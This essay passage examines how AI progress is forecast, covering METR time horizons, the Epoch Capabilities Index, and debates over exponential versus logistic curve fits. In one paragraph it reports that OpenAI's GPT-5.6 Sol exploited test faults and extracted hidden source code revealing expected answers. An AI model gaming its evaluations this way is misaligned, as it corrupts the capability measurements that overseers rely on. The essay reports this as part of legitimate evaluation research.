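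Extrapolating from a short period can also support scepticism. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), an essay that cites Hanson's estimate, argues against a 10% chance of advanced AI within ten years. Its simplest argument is that if advanced AI were that close, ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time. The last candidate was AlphaGo's victory at Go in March 2016, and nothing comparable had followed by late 2018.

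That gap of about two and a half years is weak evidence of a lull. If breakthroughs arrived at random and averaged one every three years, a gap at least that long would follow 43% of them. People can also miss a breakthrough when it happens. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, in the middle of the supposed lull.

*Thoughts on short timelines* considers that progress might speed up, but argues that AI already had plenty of money and excitement, that money cannot quickly produce more highly talented researchers, and that gradual attributes of a technology, such as the top speed of cars, usually improve steadily with investment. It puts the chance of advanced AI within ten years at no more than 1–2%.

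In a comment on the essay, a reader named Matthew put the chance of advanced AI by 2030 at 20% or more, partly because almost all the gains in AI performance had come in the previous ten years. Another commenter, Brian, replied that longer-term charts tended to show fairly steady improvement from well before then. Matthew also offered to bet on nearer events. He expected that within a decade AI would write text that readers could not reliably tell from a journalist's, do secondary-school mathematics, and control a robotic hand at least as well as a small animal. AI has since gone far beyond secondary-school mathematics. The essay's main forecast is still open because its ten years run until late 2028.

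### What has happened since

Advanced AI has not arrived, so Hanson's "at least a century" could still prove right. But the method also implies how far each field should have come by now. Cardie's 20% in twenty years is one percentage point a year, which would put language processing about a third of the way to human level in 2026. Kautz's answer would put it at 15%. These figures are hard to reconcile with what chatbots can now do, even allowing for the language tasks that lagged.

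A steady pace fits robotics better. Legault's answer implies that the field would be between 7% and 8% of the way there in 2026, which is consistent with the slow progress of household robots. But robotics is a poor guide to cognitive work.

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that the veterans' experience was a good guide if AI researchers still had similar problems, tools, people and incentives, but "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant." The tools did change in language research. Kautz noticed the acceleration in 2016 but still answered 10%, because the question asked about the whole twenty years.

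Even estimates based on a much shorter window can underestimate progress. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours essay on AGI by 2030, worked out what AI would look like by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that his numbers were too low. Eighteen months of fast progress cannot settle what will happen over a century, but they are evidence against a constant pace.

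Hanson still expects a long wait. In *AI risk again*, a March 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that past trends pointed to an economic transition, most likely driven by AI, "in the next few centuries". ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and he compared the excitement over chatbots to bursts of anxiety about automation that had recurred roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of about 2150. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. His date is more than two centuries earlier than the median from his survey, and close to the 2162 implied by the eight veterans of 2016.

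Hanson wrote that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain" because the mind feels simpler than it is. He meant this as a warning to optimists, but it applies just as well to an expert who says that a field has come 5% of the way. Hanson looked instead at AI's share of the world's income, which is tiny compared with that of human workers and, he said, had been rising very slowly.

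Payments are easier to check than an expert's sense of distance, but extending their trend in a straight line raises the same difficulty about pace. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed extrapolating the fraction of the economy that AI has automated, which they said Hanson likes to do. They rejected this method, which gives an answer of centuries. They preferred to ask how many core abilities AI needs to have a very broad economic effect, and how many it had gained in the past ten or fifteen years. This is also an estimate of how much of the way has been covered, and someone has to decide which abilities to count.

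"Current rates of progress" is also ambiguous. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's first post. Over 380 years, or nineteen more such periods, the same rate would multiply computing power by 10^57, far more than any physical computer could provide. Human-level ability probably doesn't require nearly that much, since the human brain runs on about twenty watts. So either the growth in computing ends early and progress has to continue without it, or the remaining 95% of the way requires much less growth than the first 5% suggests.

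Hanson discusses the relation between computing and progress in *Is AGI Far?* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. One segment covers computing power growing exponentially while automation grows steadily, and another covers reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. If automation does grow steadily, each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount of automation, and a straight-line forecast is right as long as the doublings continue. If later doublings add more than earlier ones, as they seem to have done for language, a straight line drawn through the early years gives a date that is too late.

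## How test results become a trend line

Hanson's experts judged from memory how far AI had come. Other researchers test AI systems and plot each system's score against its release date. Anyone can check a score, but a trend line also needs a scale that means the same thing from year to year, and the most common kind of score does not have one.

That score is the percentage of tasks a system gets right. It can't exceed 100, but any rising line drawn through it eventually will. The score can also barely change near the top and bottom even when the system is improving. Suppose that all the questions on a test are equally hard, that AI starts by getting 1% of them right, and that its odds of success double every year. Its score is still only 7% after three years. It then rises from 24% after five years to 56% after seven, but only from 91% after ten years to 95% after eleven. The scores alone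 would look like years of failure, a breakthrough and a slowdown, although the odds doubled every year.

When the leading systems all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers call this saturation, and they usually respond by writing a harder test. A system that scores 95% on the old test might score 10% on the new one, so the two scores can't be plotted on the same line. Ten years of results therefore form a series of short curves, one for each test. METR connects them using how long the tasks take people, and Epoch AI does so using systems that have taken more than one test.

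### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

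METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

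AI systems get the same instructions and make six to eight separate attempts at each task. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to each system's results:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are one to one, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Some tasks are variations on one problem, so METR gives each of them less weight. A family of sixteen similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

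In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry gives the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry's figures also imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two horizons give a β of about 0.6 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10.2 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
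| 4 hours | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 48 hours | 0.44 to 1 | 30% |

The last row is itself an extrapolation, because no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

METR repeats this for each system and plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, so that every doubling takes up the same height. The points fall close to a straight line, which means the horizons have grown exponentially. The method doesn't guarantee this result because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons.

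### What a 12-hour horizon means

The 12 hours in Opus 4.6's horizon describe the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, not how long the model can work alone. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the figure also doesn't represent 12 hours of work by someone who knows the job. METR compares these people to a new hire or a freelancer rather than an engineer who has worked on the same code for years.

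The steps within a task also have to depend on one another. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 50% partly reflects chance on each task and partly reflects which tasks a system can do. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.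 A system that has failed a task once will therefore often fail it again.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, published a list of the measure's limitations with METR in January 2026. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

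### Running out of long tasks

To locate a system's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it passes. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that systems failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally and called the task suite nearly saturated.

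Because there are so few hard tasks to fix the far end of the curve, results on easy tasks can move it. Barry showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks had kept the original curve shallow. Removing them made the curve steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

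METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

The next measurement was less reliable because the model cheated. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it excluded them. The interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work.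 METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

So METR needed harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite has tasks that would take people far longer, and some that call for judgement and have no simple right answer. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models were still improving after they reached the top of the old suite, so a forecaster who had taken the crowding there for a slowdown in AI would have been wrong.

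### Criticism of METR's tasks

A model's time horizon depends on the tasks in the suite, and METR chose them without a strict rule. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the horizons of existing models changed. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and an early GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Higher recent points and lower old ones make the trend line steeper, and METR's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

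Kwa accepts that the choice of tasks may introduce a bias. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. If its staff guess well, the suite will contain many tasks on which AI is about to improve and few on which it is stuck.

A small group of tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. METR has published about 15% of the suite, so a developer could in principle train a model on those tasks. When Barry left them out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Most of Opus 4.6's drop came from a handful of tasks about improving machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and Barry thinks the model is simply good at this sort of problem.

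The human times are uncertain too. Barry's analysis for METR suggests that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. These errors matter most for long tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more. The tasks listed as longest are also likely to be there partly because someone overestimated their length. Barry's rough correction for these errors would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%.

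Another of METR's choices probably makes the horizons too short. METR ignores failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But a failed ten-hour attempt may also mean that the task takes more than ten hours. An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), took failed attempts into account and got horizons 28–47% longer.

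METR's reply, as Kwa gives it, is that people should not care much about any one horizon. Kwa has "no idea" whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR put at 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR set out to estimate the rate of growth, and many errors do not affect it. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the whole line moves up without becoming steeper. Errors in single points also matter less when the points are so far apart. Kwa says it makes little difference whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. That sixfold uncertainty is less than three doublings, and there are more than twelve doublings between three seconds and the horizon of Opus 4.5.

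ErnestScribbler's results support this reply. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

The reply is weaker against errors that grow with task length. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend line would be too shallow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the long tasks have only estimated times. The growth rate since 2019 is therefore better supported than the rate over the latest year or two, which short-term forecasts tend to use.

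### Equal multiples and unequal steps

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same height as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two increases are equally hard for AI.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty is a straight-line function of the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so each doubling of that time makes the task harder by the same amount. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that could bend to fit the results. They also estimated how hard each task was for AI based on which systems had passed it.

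Their curve is close to straight over most of its length, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI. A small improvement in an AI system can therefore move its time horizon across most of the range. Going from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one is almost two doublings on METR's chart, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it involved a much smaller change in success rates than similar jumps elsewhere.

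To check whether the bend was real, the researchers split the tasks into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups, predicted results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all twelve scores. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mainly GPT-4-era models. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

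Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have risen exponentially, but their result makes some of the detail in the chart less informative. For instance, a burst of growth within the flat stretch may show little more than that the tasks there are about equally hard. They also set aside whether METR's tasks represent real software work, so their support for the rise does not answer the criticism of the sample.

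### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, joins up old and new tests without timing any humans. It uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who have sat different papers. Each AI model gets one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, D, and another for its steepness, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

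score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a steepness of one, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. A model one unit worse scores 27%.

Suppose that model A scores 88% on an old test and 27% on a new one, both with a steepness of one. Model A is two units above the old test and one unit below the new one, so the new test is three units harder. Model B takes only the new test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that test and two units above model A. We would therefore expect it to score 98% on the old test. Epoch AI makes this kind of comparison for many models and benchmarks at once, and looks for the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the scores. A new test can replace a saturated one as long as enough models have taken both.

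The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 an index of 2.7 and later, after changing the scale, 150. A model at 150 is not twice as capable as one at 75, just as the year 2000 is not twice as late as the year 1000. Gaps between models do have a narrow meaning. If the formula uses the right curve, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the index can combine many benchmarks, but in exchange it is harder to interpret than a time horizon.

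The index has risen in close to a straight line, while time horizons have curved sharply upwards. Both can describe the same progress. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score from METR's tasks, also in arbitrary units, and compared it with the logarithm of METR's horizons. After they adjusted the zero point and the size of the unit, the two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact fit. A steady gain in the ability score therefore corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

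### Whether capability has units at all

Some critics conclude that no chart can show how fast AI is improving in general, because no scale of general capability has meaningful units. Mineralogists have a similar problem with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which of them scratches which. The ranking is correct, but it doesn't measure how much harder one mineral is than another. Diamond, at 10, is only one step above corundum, yet instruments that measure hardness directly put it several times higher. Mineralogists can use those instruments to find the real differences, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for general capability.

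How large an advance in AI looks depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. METR estimated horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. That increase was larger in hours than all previous AI progress put together, but it was only a little over one doubling, after more than a dozen earlier ones. Deciding which description better captures the gain in ability requires already knowing how ability relates to hours.

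The objection also applies to the Epoch index. The gaps it shows between models depend on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and would change the gaps, although the order of the models would stay much the same. Test writers also choose tasks that are hard for current models, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure. METR selects its tasks in a similar way, so a speed-up in both the index and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were unrelated.

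This is a strong objection to statements about how many times more capable AI has become, such as the projection of a 5000-fold increase by 2030. It is much weaker against the claim that AI has improved a great deal, since a ranking is enough to support that. It is also compatible with a forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks by a certain year, because the forecast is about hours of human work, which have a meaning outside the test. Kwa makes only this sort of claim for the time horizon, describing it as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people on software and research tasks.

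But even a forecast in hours assumes that human time will keep tracking difficulty for AI as tasks get longer, which Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to take for granted. If there is another range, between a week and a month, where difficulty barely rises, a small improvement could carry AI across it almost at once. If difficulty instead rises steeply there, horizons could stall while AI keeps improving as fast as before. Kwa adds that people usually do months-long work with others, and as of January 2026 none of METR's tasks involved interacting with a human. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one entirely alone. Kwa thinks METR's tasks don't determine which meaning is right.

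## Which curve fits, and how far it can be projected

METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but a forecaster has to decide how that line continues. The usual choices are an exponential curve, which never slows down, and a logistic curve, or sigmoid, which starts like an exponential and then levels off.

### Two curves with the same beginning

An exponential with doubling time d has the formula

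h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the starting value and t is the time since then. A logistic curve has the formula

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − c)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the early growth rate, and c is the date of the inflection point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and its yearly gains begin to shrink. Well before that date, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the formula is approximately L × e^(k(t − c)), an exponential with a doubling time of 0.69/k. The gap between the logistic curve and this exponential, as a percentage of the exponential's value, equals the percentage of the ceiling the logistic curve has reached. The logistic curve is therefore 1% below the exponential when it is at 1% of its ceiling, and 50% below it at the inflection point.

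The table follows a time horizon of one hour that doubles every six months, with no ceiling and with two different ceilings.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 39 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 72 | 250 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 91 | 929 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 98 | 2,906 |

After two years, the curve with the lower ceiling is only 14% below the exponential. That gap is too small to detect in METR's data, where the estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, with a 95% interval of 117 to 480 minutes. A slowdown would therefore become obvious only after it had happened.

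One ceiling is 100 times as high as the other, but the inflection points are only 3.3 years apart, because each doubling of the ceiling postpones the slowdown by one doubling time. So even though every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, we can't predict much about the next few years from that without a rough estimate of the ceiling.

### Doubling times from different starting points

In March 2025 METR compared three curves for models released since early 2019. An exponential that doubled about every seven months fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Ge and colleagues report that the exponential had an R² of 0.98. This is limited evidence for the exponential, because the data run from GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds at most, to models with horizons of about an hour, and many steadily rising curves would have a high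 R² over such a wide range. It is also little help in judging whether the last doubling or two came early or late.

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it recalculated the doubling time for three periods.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

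The two figures for the whole period agree partly because METR did not retest its oldest models, such as GPT-2, and used their old horizons in both calculations. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives later fits for 26 models released up to April 2026, with doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, so a few more months of releases made little difference.

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting point moves later, so growth has sped up. A single exponential cannot match this because its doubling time is constant. A single logistic curve fits even worse, because its percentage growth falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point.

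Some of the speed-up may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, since most leading models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons in that range. But horizons also grew fast above 30 minutes. On the new tasks, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months.

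*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, takes 3.5 months as the recent doubling time. At that rate horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate. Its guess is that growth will return to the older rate in 2026 or 2027. If the faster rate lasted two years, horizons would remain about ten times longer after the slowdown than if the older rate had held throughout.

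The speed-up is less clear in the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Readers of the essay pointed out that this horizon seemed to stall after GPT-4, jumped in the next generation of models, and then returned to roughly its old slope. Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon caused excitement, was on the same straight line as the earlier OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5.2. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar, but a forecaster who cares about reliable work has reason to check both.

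### Ten years from a 16-hour horizon

If Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon doubled every seven months, it would double about 17 times in ten years and reach over two million hours. The table divides the results by 2,000, the number of hours in a working year.

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Horizon after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17.1 | 1,160 working years |
| 3.5 months | 34.3 | 170 million working years |
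| 89 days | 41.0 | 18 billion working years |

The last figure is about five years' work by everyone now employed in the world.

Rounding the doubling time alone changes these results a great deal. METR gives its overall doubling time as 196 days but also as seven months, which is about 213 days. Using 196 days instead of seven months raises the first result from 1,160 working years to nearly 3,300. Using 105 days instead of 3.5 months, a difference of a day and a half, raises the second from 170 million to 240 million.

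A forecast horizon of 170 million years isn't a prediction about any particular piece of work, and nobody could check it, because METR cannot time a person on a task that takes even a thousand years. A large team might finish a thousand-year task in a decade, but the time would then depend on how well the team divided the work.

The calculation is more useful for its early years. Going from 16 hours to a full working year takes seven doublings, which is about four years at the slower rate and two at the faster. On either trend, the measure reaches the length of a substantial human project well before the ten years are up, and the later values hardly matter. Someone who expects AI to stay below that level for decades must either expect the trend to slow within a few years or explain why long horizons on tests would not mean long projects in practice.

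Some evidence supports the second possibility. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's published results for AI on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than METR's tasks, and a constant gap would only delay the forecast. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, though four months is a short period from which to project this trend too.

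### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

METR's doubling times show a speed-up on one set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index from several mathematics tests, and an index from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI tried eight curves on each dataset. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Others bent upwards by various amounts, up to a hyperbola, and one used separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The METR data were already logarithms, so a straight line there meant exponential growth and an upward bend meant something faster.

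A curve with more adjustable parameters will usually pass closer to the points it was fitted to, so Epoch AI scored the curves on points not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's prediction error on models from the following six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test. It also checked whether leaving out a single model changed which curve scored best.

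Other curves predicted three of the measures better than a steady line from 2023 onwards. The best predictor across those three was the pair of lines, on which reasoning models start with a jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. But several upward-bending curves did about as well on each measure, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Two steady lines, a gentle bend and a hyperbola may all predict the next six months well, but their ten-year forecasts would be very different.

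A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best, so they showed no acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models much for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the result fits a pattern in the other three measures, which all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on skills that a computer cannot check.

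METR's November 2026 tests included some of those skills. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The staff rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this task and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These ratings show improvement, but they aren't numerical, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

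None of the eight curves Epoch AI tested has a ceiling, so the tests could not show whether a logistic curve fits better. The results are evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but they do not rule out that the faster phase will level off.

Newer evidence suggests a further speed-up. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of that earlier period was already part of the fast phase. But METR says that much of the evidence it found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders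 cannot check it.

### A logistic curve fitted in early 2026

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues made the most detailed case for a slowdown. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. If that was right, growth had already passed its fastest point, although METR had said that any inflection was far in the future.

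They fitted the curve to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. On a scale of minutes, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5, though for GPT-2 it would mean being off by a factor of several hundred. The curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Their horizons on the old tasks, from o3 to Codex Max, were 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes, which do look more like a straight line than explosive growth.

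Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation. In their fuller model, a system's horizon is the product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from a model's size, data and general training. Reasoning ability comes from training it to think in steps, and is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes to the total. On this account, the total kept rising because reasoning ability began to grow just as base ability began to level off. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

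They also proved a theorem about products of evenly spaced logistic curves. Before any of the curves bends, the product grows exponentially at the sum of their individual rates. Each time a curve levels off, the growth rate drops by that curve's contribution, and the product stops growing after the last one levels off. The theorem shows how several S-curves in a row can look like one long exponential. On its own, though, it predicts that growth keeps slowing, whereas METR and Epoch AI found that growth sped up. Growth in the fitted model can speed up only because reasoning enters as a new factor in 2024.

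To compare curves, Ge and colleagues calculated the average squared error of each. Taking the square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two abilities, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two abilities, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
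| Two abilities, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The ranking is weak evidence about the shape of progress. A product of two exponentials can match METR's single exponential almost exactly if the contribution of reasoning is very small, so it ought to fit at least as well. It did three times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to passes and fails on individual tasks, then scored it on horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

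The next models scored far above the single logistic curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best horizons in June 2025 were around 100 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. The paper does not include Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR published a figure of 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was above the implied ceiling.

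The two-ability model does somewhat better because it stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. But extending that trend from Codex Max's 173 minutes gives a horizon of only about six hours in July, and by then the best measured horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's later tasks showed no sign of the plateau either.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is available. Suppose three measurements, taken a year apart, are 1, 4 and 16 hours. An exponential fits these exactly, so the fitted curve has no ceiling. If the last measurement is 15 hours instead, the logistic curve through the points has a ceiling of 136 hours. If it is 14, the ceiling is 64 hours. If it is 17, no logistic curve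 passes through all three points. METR's estimates for recent models are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so errors of one hour in 16 are far too small for it to detect.

*Sigmoids Behaving Badly* (2021), by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and Rei England, found the same weakness in other fields that use these curves, such as the study of epidemics and the spread of technologies. Logistic curves often fit a completed process very well, but they tend to predict badly unless the data extend from before the inflection point to after it. Measurements from the growth phase contain very little information about what will later slow the growth. This is a reason to distrust any ceiling fitted to METR's points in early 2026, though a ceiling may still exist.

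### "The Sigmoids Won't Save You"

If forecasters can't tell from the data when growth will slow, they need another way to judge how long it will last. Scott Alexander suggests one in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential ends, but objects to people who assume it will end just when they happen to be looking.

His examples are forecasts that repeated this mistake. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that birth rates were about to level off in countries where they kept falling. Official forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar power installations would stop accelerating, but they didn't. He ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues first.

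Alexander chose his examples of premature predictions after seeing how they turned out, so they cannot show how often such predictions are premature. Other trends did stop. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and stalled in the mid-2000s. Alexander describes how the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. This continued until nobody wanted to pay for the next. Ge and colleagues see AI progress similarly. They disagree with Alexander less about the shape of progress than about whether another technology as useful as reasoning will arrive in time.

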